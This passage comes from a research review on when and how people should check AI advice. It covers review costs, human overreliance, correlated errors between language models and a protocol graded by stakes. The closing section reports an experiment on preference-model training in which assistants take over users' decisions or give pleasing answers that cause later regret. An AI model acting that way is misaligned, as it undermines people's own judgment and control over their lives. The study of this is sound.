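| 1% | about £16,600 | £167 |
| 0.1% | about £167,000 | £1,667 |

Even if only one recommendation in a thousand is wrong, the £50 review is worth paying for when someone could lose a £300,000 house. It isn't worth paying for when they're booking a holiday, although a quick lookup might be worthwhile.

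The cost of a check therefore matters as much as the accuracy of the AI. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated companies, argues that a tool can pay for itself even if people review everything, as long as checking the work is much cheaper than producing it. That is the case when the work is copying figures out of documents, but when it depends on judgment, checking can take nearly as long as deciding from scratch.

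Checking also teaches people how often the AI is wrong, a benefit the rule leaves out. Nobody using a chatbot knows *p* exactly, and it can differ greatly between a question about saving habits and one about pension tax. *When Should Users Check?* (2025), which models when people should confirm the steps of an AI agent, suggests that as errors become rare, checks matter less for catching them and more for keeping people's trust at the right level. Checking an occasional small matter can be worthwhile for that reason, even if the chance of catching an error wouldn't justify the effort on its own.

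### When review makes decisions worse

Even if review cost nothing, it would do more harm than good in the first example once fewer than about 0.8% of recommendations were wrong, because false rejections would outweigh the errors caught. Real reviewers may also perform worse than the imaginary one. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewing an AI's assessments of teaching videos caught 44% of the errors that the researchers had planted and objected to 10% of the correct assessments. At those rates, the average gain from reviewing the £10,000 decision would fall from £202.50 to £75.

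Doctors did no better in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. When the AI suggested a wrong diagnosis, the doctors' first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations, so they caught at most 43% of its errors. But doctors who never saw the AI's suggestions made the same mistake in 19 of 47 such consultations, and the difference could be due to chance. Some cases seem to mislead both doctors and AI, so a human reviewer isn't fully independent either.

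The broadest evidence on review comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined more than 300 results from over 100 experiments comparing people working with AI to people and AI working alone. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. It did better than the human alone when the human was the stronger of the two, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger.

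Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), by the same team, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse by 0.35 standard deviations than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. This second comparison is demanding because people often can't tell beforehand which will be better. Its average also mixes people who accepted wrong answers with people who rejected right ones, so it doesn't show how much harm came from overriding the AI.

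In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) had 13 doctors diagnose 100 images, first alone and then, three months later, with an image-reading AI that was right 95% of the time.

| Doctors | Right alone | Right with AI | Accepted the AI's diagnosis when it differed from their first one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professors | 78.7% | 89.7% | 65.8% |
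| Senior residents | 65.0% | 93.8% | 84.0% |
| Junior residents | 54.4% | 86.6% | 79.7% |

Every group did far better with the AI than without it, but none matched the AI alone. The professors knew the most but still did worse than the senior residents, probably because they overrode the AI more often. When doctors rejected its diagnosis, they were right only 31.7% of the time. The test may make the AI look better than it is, because the researchers kept only images on which two specialists had agreed. This removed many of the ambiguous cases where a doctor's judgment might help most.

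Experts made similar mistakes with Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* reports that examiners disregarded a correct AI suggestion and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. Experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct first diagnosis even though the AI agreed with it.

These overrides were more harmful than the false rejections in the first example, because the doctors replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Such errors can make *B* as large as *L* in the rule. If a false rejection in the £10,000 decision also led to a £10,000 loss, false rejections would cost 0.95 × 0.05 × £10,000 = £475 on average. The check would then lose money, because it prevents only £300 of losses. Someone who doubts a recommendation should apply the same standard to their own alternative before acting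 on it.

Some people override AI advice well. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. When they did, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better, apparently because they were more likely to use relevant information the algorithm lacked and less likely to overreact to striking events. This suggests that a sensible test before rejecting AI advice is whether you know something relevant that the AI doesn't.

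Review can also work well. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people used an AI to help check whether requests for a court judgment met the legal requirements. They caught most of its mistakes and gained more by accepting its correct advice than they lost by accepting its errors. They could check each requirement separately against the case documents, which few personal decisions allow.

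### A second AI as reviewer

AI reviewers cost almost nothing, and about a third of users in the F-Secure survey have had AI fact-check AI. This helps to the extent that the second system catches errors the first review missed.

Suppose again that 5% of recommendations are wrong and the first review catches 60% of them, leaving 2%. An equally good second reviewer with independent errors would catch 60% of those, leaving 0.8%. If the second reviewer caught only 20% of the errors the first missed, 1.6% would remain.

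For the £10,000 decision, the independent reviewer would prevent another £120 of losses on average, and the reviewer with correlated errors only £40. Each would also make false rejections, which would cost about £45 if they occurred at the same 5% rate and independently of the first reviewer's. The reviewer with correlated errors would then cause more losses than it prevented, even if it were free.

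Language models' errors are strongly correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared over 350 models. In one set of multiple-choice tests, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. Progress in AI may therefore make errors rarer without making a second model much better at catching those that remain.

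Adding more models helps less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related, and counted an answer as right if it matched the majority of 100 people. If *k* judges have an average error correlation of *r*, a standard formula gives the number of independent votes they are worth:

effective votes = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)·*r*)

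Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more such judges could never raise this above 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong. Some of these errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, but Kohli found that differences in difficulty explained only a small part of the shortfall on the main test.

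Choosing a model from another company may not help much. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found an average error correlation of 0.53 between models from the same family and 0.46 between models from different families on a mixed set of questions. The gap was smaller on harder questions. In a wider test, all 67 models failed the same 17 of 330 maths problems (5.2%), so no vote among them could have produced a right answer to any of those problems.

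The correlation may be even higher for predictions, which much advice about money and relationships depends on. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites earlier work in which the correlation between human forecasters was usually 0.1 to 0.3. The human forecasters answered different questions, so the comparison is rough.

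A different model can still find errors that the first one misses. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) used 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) containing 150 planted errors. Claude Opus 4.6, which had written the pieces, found 56 of the errors when it reviewed them in a new conversation. A second review by the same model raised the total to 64, and a review by GPT-5.4 instead raised it to 85. The repeat review caught about 9% of the 94 errors that the first had missed, and GPT-5.4 caught 31%. GPT-5.4 did less well on these errors than on the full set, where it found 43% on its own.

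These percentages are uncertain because Claude found 56, 37 and 29 errors in its three reviews. Two GPT-5.4 reviews did almost as well as one review by each model, which suggests that part of the gain came from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than a different one. Together, the two models still missed 65 errors.

A second AI can also mislead people by agreeing with their wrong answers. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) had expert trivia players answer questions, see suggestions from two AI teammates and then give a final answer. Overall, teams missed a correct suggestion (3.9%) more often than they gave up a correct answer for a wrong one (1.7%). But when one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, the rate of missed correct suggestions rose to 64.5%. Someone who keeps asking chatbots until one agrees with them may become more confident without learning anything.

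### Choosing an AI reviewer

The reviewer that catches the most errors isn't always the most useful. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026), a small Gemini model solved 100 olympiad maths problems. Three reviewers checked the same solutions, and the Gemini model revised any they rejected.

| Reviewer | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Right after revision |
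|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 52% |
| The same model | 85% | 35% | 58% |
| A different, mid-sized model | 56% | 2% | 64% |
| A weak model | 4% | 0% | 52% |

The improvement from the same model's review could be due to chance. That review did little damage only because the model ignored most of its 18 wrong objections. In the three cases where it changed its answer, it replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

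If these rates applied to the £10,000 decision and the reviews were free, the same model's review would be worth £92.50 on average and the different model's £261. If the original advice were wrong 1% of the time, the same model's review would lose about £260 on average, while the different model's would still gain about £36. Rates from hard maths problems won't carry over exactly to everyday advice, but they show why false alarms matter more as the original advice improves.

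A reviewer's instructions also affect how often it raises false alarms. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), AI reviewers wrongly accepted only about 1% of faulty programs. They rejected 10.6% of the programs labelled correct, and 16.0% when the researchers also asked them to explain the problem and fix it. Many of these rejected programs turned out to be faulty, but asking for explanations and fixes still increased false alarms among the correct ones.

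The reliability of a warning also depends on the type of problem reported. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested AI reviewers on scientific papers and found that 67% of the mathematical problems they reported in machine-learning papers were clearly false, compared with 3% of general problems.

### Asking the same model to recheck

Asking "are you sure?" works best when the model can test its answer against explicit conditions. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, asked five models to review their own answers. On a logic puzzle whose answer must satisfy every condition, Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 75.6% to 93.6% without changing any correct answers to wrong ones. On a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, the same model changed 12.75% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong, so its accuracy fell slightly.

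Most personal advice is closer to the second case. A model can check a travel plan against a list of dates, but no list of conditions establishes that someone should leave a job.

Getting the same answer repeatedly is also weak evidence that it is right. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed models' answers to questions that were each asked 50 times. For most graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. Newer models make fewer mistakes on such questions, but asking again still can't reveal a mistake that a model makes every time.

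A model may check its own answer better if the answer is presented as someone else's work. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often miss errors in their own output but catch the same errors in text from another source. However, in Song's experiment, Claude did about equally well whether it reviewed its work in the original conversation or a new one, so this may not help newer models much.

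### Which checks are independent?

The practical test of an independent check is whether it could expose the error even if every AI made the same mistake.

| Possible error | Independent check | Check likely to repeat the error |
|---|---|---|
| A court decision doesn't say what a brief claims | Open the decision and search for the quoted words | Ask an AI whether the citation is correct |
| A pension payment will trigger a tax charge | Apply the tax authority's published rule to the actual figures | Give a second chatbot the same summary |
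| One fund costs more than another | Work out the fees with a calculator | Ask the AI to explain its choice |
| A message misstates what the sender wants | Compare it with a note the sender wrote before asking the AI | Ask the AI whether its draft sounds right |

A web search is independent only if the person opens a source instead of relying on an AI answer shown with the results.

AI can still make an independent check less work by finding the evidence. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people judged whether statements were true, with different kinds of help from an AI fact-checker. Showing them only search results and the evidence the AI had selected, without its verdict, raised their accuracy from 61.5% to 79.3% on statements that the AI had judged correctly. It didn't lower their accuracy when the AI was wrong, and no other kind of help did both. Outside sources also seem to help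 AI systems check themselves. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found that corrections based on such sources were more stable than those based on a model's own knowledge.

The measured correlations between models probably understate the problem for personal advice, because those experiments gave every model a complete question. A second chatbot given the same incomplete account, such as Maya's description of her sister, would lack the same facts as the first.

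## Which review practices reduce these errors?

Two practices have the best evidence. People who had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, ask for it or wait for it followed 48% of its wrong suggestions, compared with 64% for people who saw suggestions immediately. People who earned money for accuracy and learned immediately whether each answer was right rejected about twice as many wrong answers. General warnings help much less, and explanations can make people trust bad advice more. Opening the cited source, asking a second person and waiting before an irreversible act make sense, but the case for them comes mostly from other fields.

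A good practice raises the catch rate without raising the false rejection rate. Many practices only make people follow AI advice less often. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants received AI advice that was right 75% of the time, with varying amounts of detail and explanation. They overrode it in 30.5% of cases, and about two thirds of those overrides were of correct advice. They therefore rejected about 39% of the wrong advice (the catch rate) and about 28% of the correct advice (the false rejection rate). Adding detail and explanation changed how often participants followed the advice, but not how well they distinguished correct advice from incorrect advice.

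### Deciding before you see the answer

A forcing step requires people to think before they can accept AI output, for example by writing down their own answer first. Medicine and aviation used similar steps long before chatbots, such as checklists and a pause to reconsider a diagnosis.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues had 199 people look at photos of meals, pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a replacement. A simulated AI made suggestions and identified the right ingredient three quarters of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others either answered first and could then change their answer, had to click a button to see the suggestion, or waited 30 seconds for it. The table shows how well they picked the ingredient.

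| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing steps recovered a little under half of the accuracy people lost by seeing its suggestion, but they made no real difference to overall accuracy. Judging from the averages, when the AI was right, people with a forcing step were right about 67% of the time, compared with about 72% for people who saw the suggestion at once. That gap could be due to chance, but it is also consistent with people catching more errors partly because they trusted good advice less.

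The three forcing steps had similar effects, so the trial doesn't show that writing down an answer works better than a short wait. It also suggests that people are poor judges of what helps them, since those who trusted the AI more, or were more eager to use it again, did worse when it was wrong.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested forcing steps with 214 people, who reviewed GPT-4o's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which had planted errors. Before giving a final verdict, one group identified the assumptions behind the AI's plan, another considered what would happen if a step in the plan changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

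People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and people who did the "what if" exercise accepted the most, but neither group differed reliably from people who did no exercise. When the researchers adjusted for differences between participants, looking for assumptions was associated with less accurate feedback than doing no exercise. Participants nevertheless considered the "what if" exercise more helpful than looking for assumptions.

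Together, these trials support having people decide before they see the AI's recommendation, but they don't support every exercise that makes people stop and think. Deciding first can also lead people to keep a wrong answer. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who were more confident in their original answers were harder to persuade, and those answers were right only about half the time.

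### Rewards and immediate feedback

Forcing steps give people a chance to think but may not motivate them to do so. In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave gave 450 people the same kind of trick questions as before. For each correct answer, about half the participants earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery. This group also learned after each question whether they had answered correctly.

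| | No reward or feedback | Reward and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected the chatbot's wrong answers | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Followed its right answers | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Right on a question without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |

This is one of the few practices that helped people reject bad advice without making them reject more good advice. Some of the gain probably came from effort, since people also did much better when they had no chatbot to consult. People who used the practice still followed more than half of the chatbot's wrong answers.

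Shaw and Nave always combined the reward with the feedback, so their experiment can't show which mattered more. Money alone seems to have a smaller effect. In the film-trivia experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, payment made people who received bad AI advice somewhat more accurate, but they still did much worse than people without AI.

Feedback alone has a clearer effect, although the effect depends on the question. In their first experiment, Jones and colleagues told 123 students the correct answer after each discussion with an AI adviser. An adviser that was always wrong won 56% of its disagreements on the first question and 35% on the fourth. But on a fifth question, chosen because the student was unsure about it, the same adviser won 61% of the time. People usually turn to AI when they are unsure, so the 61% figure may be closer to real life.

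Feedback can also make people too trusting. After being right four times in a row, an adviser persuaded 23 of 24 students to accept a wrong answer. Someone who has had a year of good advice from a chatbot is in a similar position when it first makes a serious mistake.

Feedback this prompt and clear is rare outside the laboratory. Keeping a record of the AI's recommendations and their outcomes might help, but no trial cited here has tested this.

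Organisations could create feedback on purpose by planting mistakes in AI advice to see whether staff notice them, as Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*. The paper does not trial this method, and a hospital that tried it would need to make sure that nobody treated a patient based on the planted advice.

### Having to answer for the result

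People may check more carefully if they expect to have to justify their decisions. The evidence is mixed and mostly concerns older kinds of automation. In the cockpit study by Mosier and colleagues, telling pilots that they would be accountable did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people in general.

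Experiments with students look more promising. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000 that students made fewer automation errors when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a simulated combat task in which 52 students used an automated aid to identify targets. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but accountability eliminated the difference. Extra accountability did more for the students than for professional pilots, perhaps because the students had much less experience of being responsible for such decisions.

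In an Arizona State University thesis, Wilkins says there is surprisingly little research on accountability and automation. Trials with chatbots would be especially useful because accountability can also make decisions worse. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla note in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that this sometimes happens when people try to anticipate what a third party wants. For example, an employee whose manager likes the company's AI system may find it safer to follow bad advice than to explain why they ignored it.

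Lawyers are already accountable for everything they sign, yet many still cite invented cases in court filings, possibly because they face consequences only if somebody notices the error. Accountability might work better if people had to show beforehand how they had checked, for example by keeping a marked copy of each source.

### Warnings and displayed uncertainty

General warnings that an AI can make mistakes seem to do little to reduce these errors. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) gave 186 medical students three ambiguous cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After the students chose one, they saw feedback, supposedly from ChatGPT, that argued for the other. Students who also saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for those who didn't.

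The students were already sceptical, so the warning had little overreliance to reduce. The estimate is also imprecise, since the results are compatible with the warning halving the odds of switching or more than doubling them. Because the cases were ambiguous, the trial can't show whether students who switched were making a mistake.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested a warning on questions with right answers. They had 400 people answer logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimate the number of beans in a jar. Participants answered, saw advice generated with GPT-4o, and answered again. One group saw only the advice, a second also saw a reminder to verify it, and a third saw the advice with words highlighted where the model was uncertain. The fourth saw the reasoning without the final answer, which they had to work out themselves.

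The table counts only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer. For the beans, any move towards the advice counts as following it.

| Advice | Logic: catch rate | Logic: false rejection rate | Beans: catch rate | Beans: false rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 44% | 34% | 15% | 9% |
| With a reminder to verify | 56% | 29% | 22% | 9% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 62% | 48% | 23% | 7% |
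| Without the final answer | 63% | 42% | 43% | 33% |

On the logic questions, the reminder was the only change that reliably improved the balance between following good advice and following bad advice, but it had no reliable effect for the beans. The researchers made many comparisons without correcting for their number, so this one improvement could be due to chance. They also suspect that people would learn to ignore a reminder they saw every day.

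A higher catch rate isn't enough if reviewers also reject more good advice, as the results for highlighting show. On the logic questions, highlighting raised the catch rate by 18 percentage points and the false rejection rate by 14, although the second increase could be chance. With 5% of advice wrong, that trade would be worthwhile only if following bad advice did about 15 times as much harm as rejecting good advice. Participants also rated the highlighted advice as less accurate and less helpful.

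Withholding the answer increased both rates sharply for the beans. Relative to the time they took on their first attempt, people also spent nearly twice as long on the advice as those who received plain advice. Some probably decided that the arithmetic wasn't worth the effort. All the participants had first answered by themselves, which is itself a forcing step, so people who ask a chatbot first may behave quite differently.

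*Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which people relied less on answers that expressed uncertainty in the first person, such as "I'm not sure, but...". Impersonal wording, such as "it's not clear", seems to have a weaker effect.

Specific warnings look more useful than general ones. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 72 doctors assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's usual accuracy and a traffic light showing how accurate three other language models judged each recommendation to be. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than doctors who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

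The traffic light showed doctors which recommendations to double-check, which a permanent label can't do. But the trial tested it only together with the accuracy figure. Other models may also spot planted errors more easily than real ones, since models tend to make the same mistakes. The traffic light would therefore probably work less well in a clinic than it did in the trial.

AI developers seem to be moving away from warnings. According to *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025), the share of language models' medical answers that included a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025. This drop may matter less than it appears to, since general disclaimers seem to have little effect.

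### Explanations

An AI's explanation comes from the same source as its recommendation, so reading it isn't an independent review. In the experiments on fluent text described earlier, explanations mostly increased reliance on wrong answers. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, concludes that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. Some experiments found different results, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the findings as conflicting.

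One reason for the conflict may be that explanations differ in how much work they save. Bo and colleagues cite the theory that people won't engage with an explanation if following it is harder than doing the task. A reference to clause 4 of the reader's lease makes advice easier to check, because the reader can turn to that clause. Three paragraphs on why the landlord is probably in the wrong make it harder to check, and a tired reader must either accept them all or start again.

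*Is That Clear?* cites two relevant experiments. In one, explanations increased people's reliance on a language model, while sources helped them reject its wrong answers. Both also made people less willing to ask follow-up questions, so even sources can lead people to stop inquiring too early. In the other, questions that prompted people to reason about an AI's answer helped them identify flawed claims. Reviewers can therefore use an explanation to find what to check, but it doesn't count as a check.

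### Training

Training seems to help less than one might hope. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

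Doctors who received only sound AI recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for doctors who received some flawed ones. The first group's first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second. These averages understate the harm, because the second group also received three sound recommendations. If those cases were unaffected, the drop in the cases with flawed recommendations was about twice as large. Using the AI was optional, and about 70% of the doctors used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

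The trial had no group of untrained doctors, so it can't show how much the course helped. The trained doctors might have done even worse without it. But the trial does show that 20 hours of training, including lessons on evaluating AI output, isn't enough protection against these errors. The doctors in Qazi and colleagues' experiment had also received AI training, and they still benefited from a traffic-light signal.

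Long professional experience partly protects against these errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when it was wrong |
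|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Without AI suggestions, the experienced radiologists would surely have rated far more than 45.5% of mammograms correctly. People who ask AI about a tax bill or a lawsuit usually know much less about the subject than even the most junior of these doctors knew about mammograms.

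Training may work better if it targets a particular error. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which only some participants received training about automation bias. In the results, published in 2000, this training made people less likely to follow wrong instructions from the automated aid, but no better at noticing problems the aid had missed. With chatbots, it might likewise be easier to teach people to look up every case in a brief than to teach them to notice an argument the AI left out.

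### Opening the sources

Source-by-source verification means listing the claims that matter and finding each one in a document that the AI didn't write. The few experiments with court requests and fact-checking in the previous section support it. So does a great deal of professional custom, since lawyers were doing this kind of checking for generations before chatbots.

But having a reliable source in view isn't enough to prevent these errors. In another experiment Skitka describes, students did a simulated flying task with an automated aid. Skitka's team told them that the aid could be wrong but that their gauges were always accurate. Six of the aid's instructions contradicted the gauges or map, which were on the same screen throughout, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none.

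The argument for a checklist is that it requires people to consult a source they could otherwise skip. For a court filing, the checklist would have one line for each citation, where the reviewer would copy the relevant sentence from the decision. A tick is weaker evidence of review, because people can tick a box without opening the decision.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a research review, describes an experiment in which 77 people worked on quizzes, summaries and travel plans with a language model whose answers had been planted with plausible false information. Participants who relied too much on the model often skipped reading the task, copied whole paragraphs and accepted false information even after hesitating. More careful users made sure they understood the task and went through the material in detail. The experiment compared people's existing habits rather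 than assigning them, so making everyone read more carefully might not have the same effect. The hesitation suggests that some people notice something is wrong and go ahead anyway. A rule requiring people to open the source before acting whenever they have doubts would target this problem.

The time a review takes depends on the number of claims to check. Looking up ten citations may take an hour, while checking a business plan with 80 factual statements could take days. It makes sense to start with the claims that would change the decision if they were false.

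### A second human reader

Many fields require a second person for serious decisions. In Britain's breast screening programme, two readers normally examine each mammogram, and many companies require two signatures for a large payment. There is less evidence on whether a second reviewer helps with AI advice, and some of it is discouraging.

The NASA report by Skitka also describes an experiment comparing people working alone with crews of two. In the published results, crews were just as likely as individuals to follow wrong instructions and to miss problems that the aid hadn't flagged. Crew members worked together and saw the same automated advice, so the second person wasn't much of an independent check. The lawyers at Butler Snow had a similar problem, since each could assume that somebody else had dealt with the citations.

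A second reader should therefore have a specific task and see the question before the AI's answer. For example, asking a friend "What would you say to her?" is better than asking "Is this message all right?", because the friend has to form a view before agreeing with the draft. This advice extends the evidence on forcing steps, but the crew experiment did not test it.

A human reader also costs the most and makes false rejections, as the experts in the *EduPanel* study did. Some people would rather risk sending a bad private message than show it to anyone, even a friend.

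### Waiting before an act that can't be undone

A delay between accepting AI advice and acting on it has the weakest evidence of these practices, because none of the trials described here tested it. *To Trust or to Think* tested a 30-second wait, but that wait came before participants saw the AI's suggestion, giving them time to form their own view.

The best support for a delay before acting comes from consumer law, which gives buyers time to cancel some purchases. Some Claude users who regretted sending messages said they felt the regret instantly. An hour's delay may have stopped them, or they may have realised what they had done only because they pressed "send".

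A delay seems most likely to help if something can change in the meantime. For example, the writer's anger may fade, a friend may reply, or the writer may find an email that contradicts their version of events. Otherwise, waiting mostly postpones the mistake. Waiting can also do harm in a medical emergency or just before a court deadline. Since people tend in the long run to regret what they didn't do, a delay should have an end date, so that someone who waits until tomorrow to apologise doesn't end up never apologising.

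### A protocol graded by stakes and reversibility

The protocol below is a synthesis, and nobody has tested it as a whole. Adding steps may not help and could make it worse, since people in Ghosh and colleagues' experiment who did both exercises did no better than those who did one. Following the cost rule, the protocol requires more work only when a mistake would be expensive or hard to reverse.

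| | A mistake is easy to undo | A mistake is hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| **It would cost little** | Act without a check | Compare the advice with what you wanted |
| **It would cost a lot** | Write down your own view before asking, then open the sources | Do the same, then ask a second person and wait |

Some of these steps have better support than others. Trials support forming your own view first, and a few trials and legal practice support opening the sources. Having a second person review the decision is a practice from other fields, where it works best if the two people judge separately. The advice to wait before acting is little more than an opinion informed by consumer law.

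This is how the full version would apply to three serious and hard-to-reverse acts.

| | A message that could end a relationship | A court filing | Moving a pension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | The sender, then someone who knows both people | The person who signs, then someone who didn't add the citations | The saver, then an adviser who earns no commission on the choice |
| Against what | A note written before asking the AI, and earlier messages | The text of every cited decision | The saver's written plan, the providers' fee documents and the published tax rules |
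| What stops the act | A guess stated as fact, or a sentence that contradicts the note | A citation, quotation or legal claim that the checker can't find in the decision | A fee, tax charge or lost benefit that the saver didn't know about |
| How long to wait | Until the next morning | No fixed wait, but no new citations after the check | A week, unless there is a real deadline |

To have a friend review a message, the sender only needs to write a two-line note stating what they want to happen and what they know for certain. The friend reads the note and the recipient's last few messages before seeing the draft. If the draft matches the note but the friend dislikes it, the sender still decides, because only the sender knows what the message is for. Routine texts, such as one about who is bringing dessert, don't need this review.

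The rule against late citations is the most important part of the filing check. In the Alabama case, a senior lawyer added citations from ChatGPT to a finished draft, and nobody opened them. Under this protocol, any new or changed citation would need its own check. If one case turned out to be invented, the filing would stop until someone had reopened every other source, since the AI may have invented others. People without a lawyer can do the first check themselves, and a law librarian may be able to help them find the decisions. For an internal memo that a colleague can correct tomorrow, the reviewer needs to check only the sources that its conclusion depends on.

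The saver should do the arithmetic before calling an adviser. Suppose a chatbot recommends moving £100,000 from a pension that charges 0.2% a year to one that charges 0.9%. The fee documents show that the move would cost an extra £700 in the first year, and the chatbot's reasons have to justify that cost. The adviser can then concentrate on what the arithmetic doesn't show, such as a guarantee the saver would lose by leaving. If the adviser objects, the saver should check the adviser's alternative the same way. Someone who puts £50 a month into a cheap, diversified fund can stop at any time, so comparing the fees once is enough.

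## What can AI developers do?

Developers can train assistants to ask what users want and to suggest specific checks, and they can design agents whose mistakes are easy to see and reverse. Ordinary training doesn't seem to produce this behaviour by itself. When Sharma and colleagues repeatedly picked the answers that a standard scoring model scored highest, Claude took over people's decisions about as often as before. OpenAI has written rules on the subject but admits its models don't yet fully follow them.

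### Training on what people like

Developers often fine-tune a language model into an assistant using a preference model, a second model that scores answers as human raters would. They train the assistant to produce answers that score highly. Because most ratings record what people like at the time, an answer that pleases someone at first and causes regret later can still score well. Users also give more thumbs-up ratings to conversations with distortion potential, so training with a preference model might lead an assistant to take over decisions.

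Sharma and colleagues tested this with 3,600 conversations invented by Claude Opus 4.5, each ending with a message that invited the AI to take over, such as a request to be told what to do. To find the conversations most likely to elicit disempowering answers, they instructed a smaller model to give such answers, sampled ten for each conversation, and kept the 360 conversations that produced the most of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 answers to each of these under normal conditions, and Opus judged which were disempowering. If a user asked for a moral verdict, for example, giving one counted as disempowering, but refusing, asking for the user's consent or turning the question back to the user's own values did not.

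The researchers then took *N* of the answers and kept the one that the preference model scored highest. Raising *N* from 1 to 32 gives the preference model more influence over the result. The researchers compared Anthropic's standard preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, with two artificial ones. One always avoided disempowering answers where it could, and the other always chose them.

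The artificial models show how much difference selection could make. If half of the possible answers to a request are disempowering and *N* is 4, all four will be disempowering about 6% of the time. The avoiding model would pick a disempowering answer only then, while the seeking model would pick one about 94% of the time. A model with no preference would stay at 50%. The standard preference model stayed close to the starting rate throughout.

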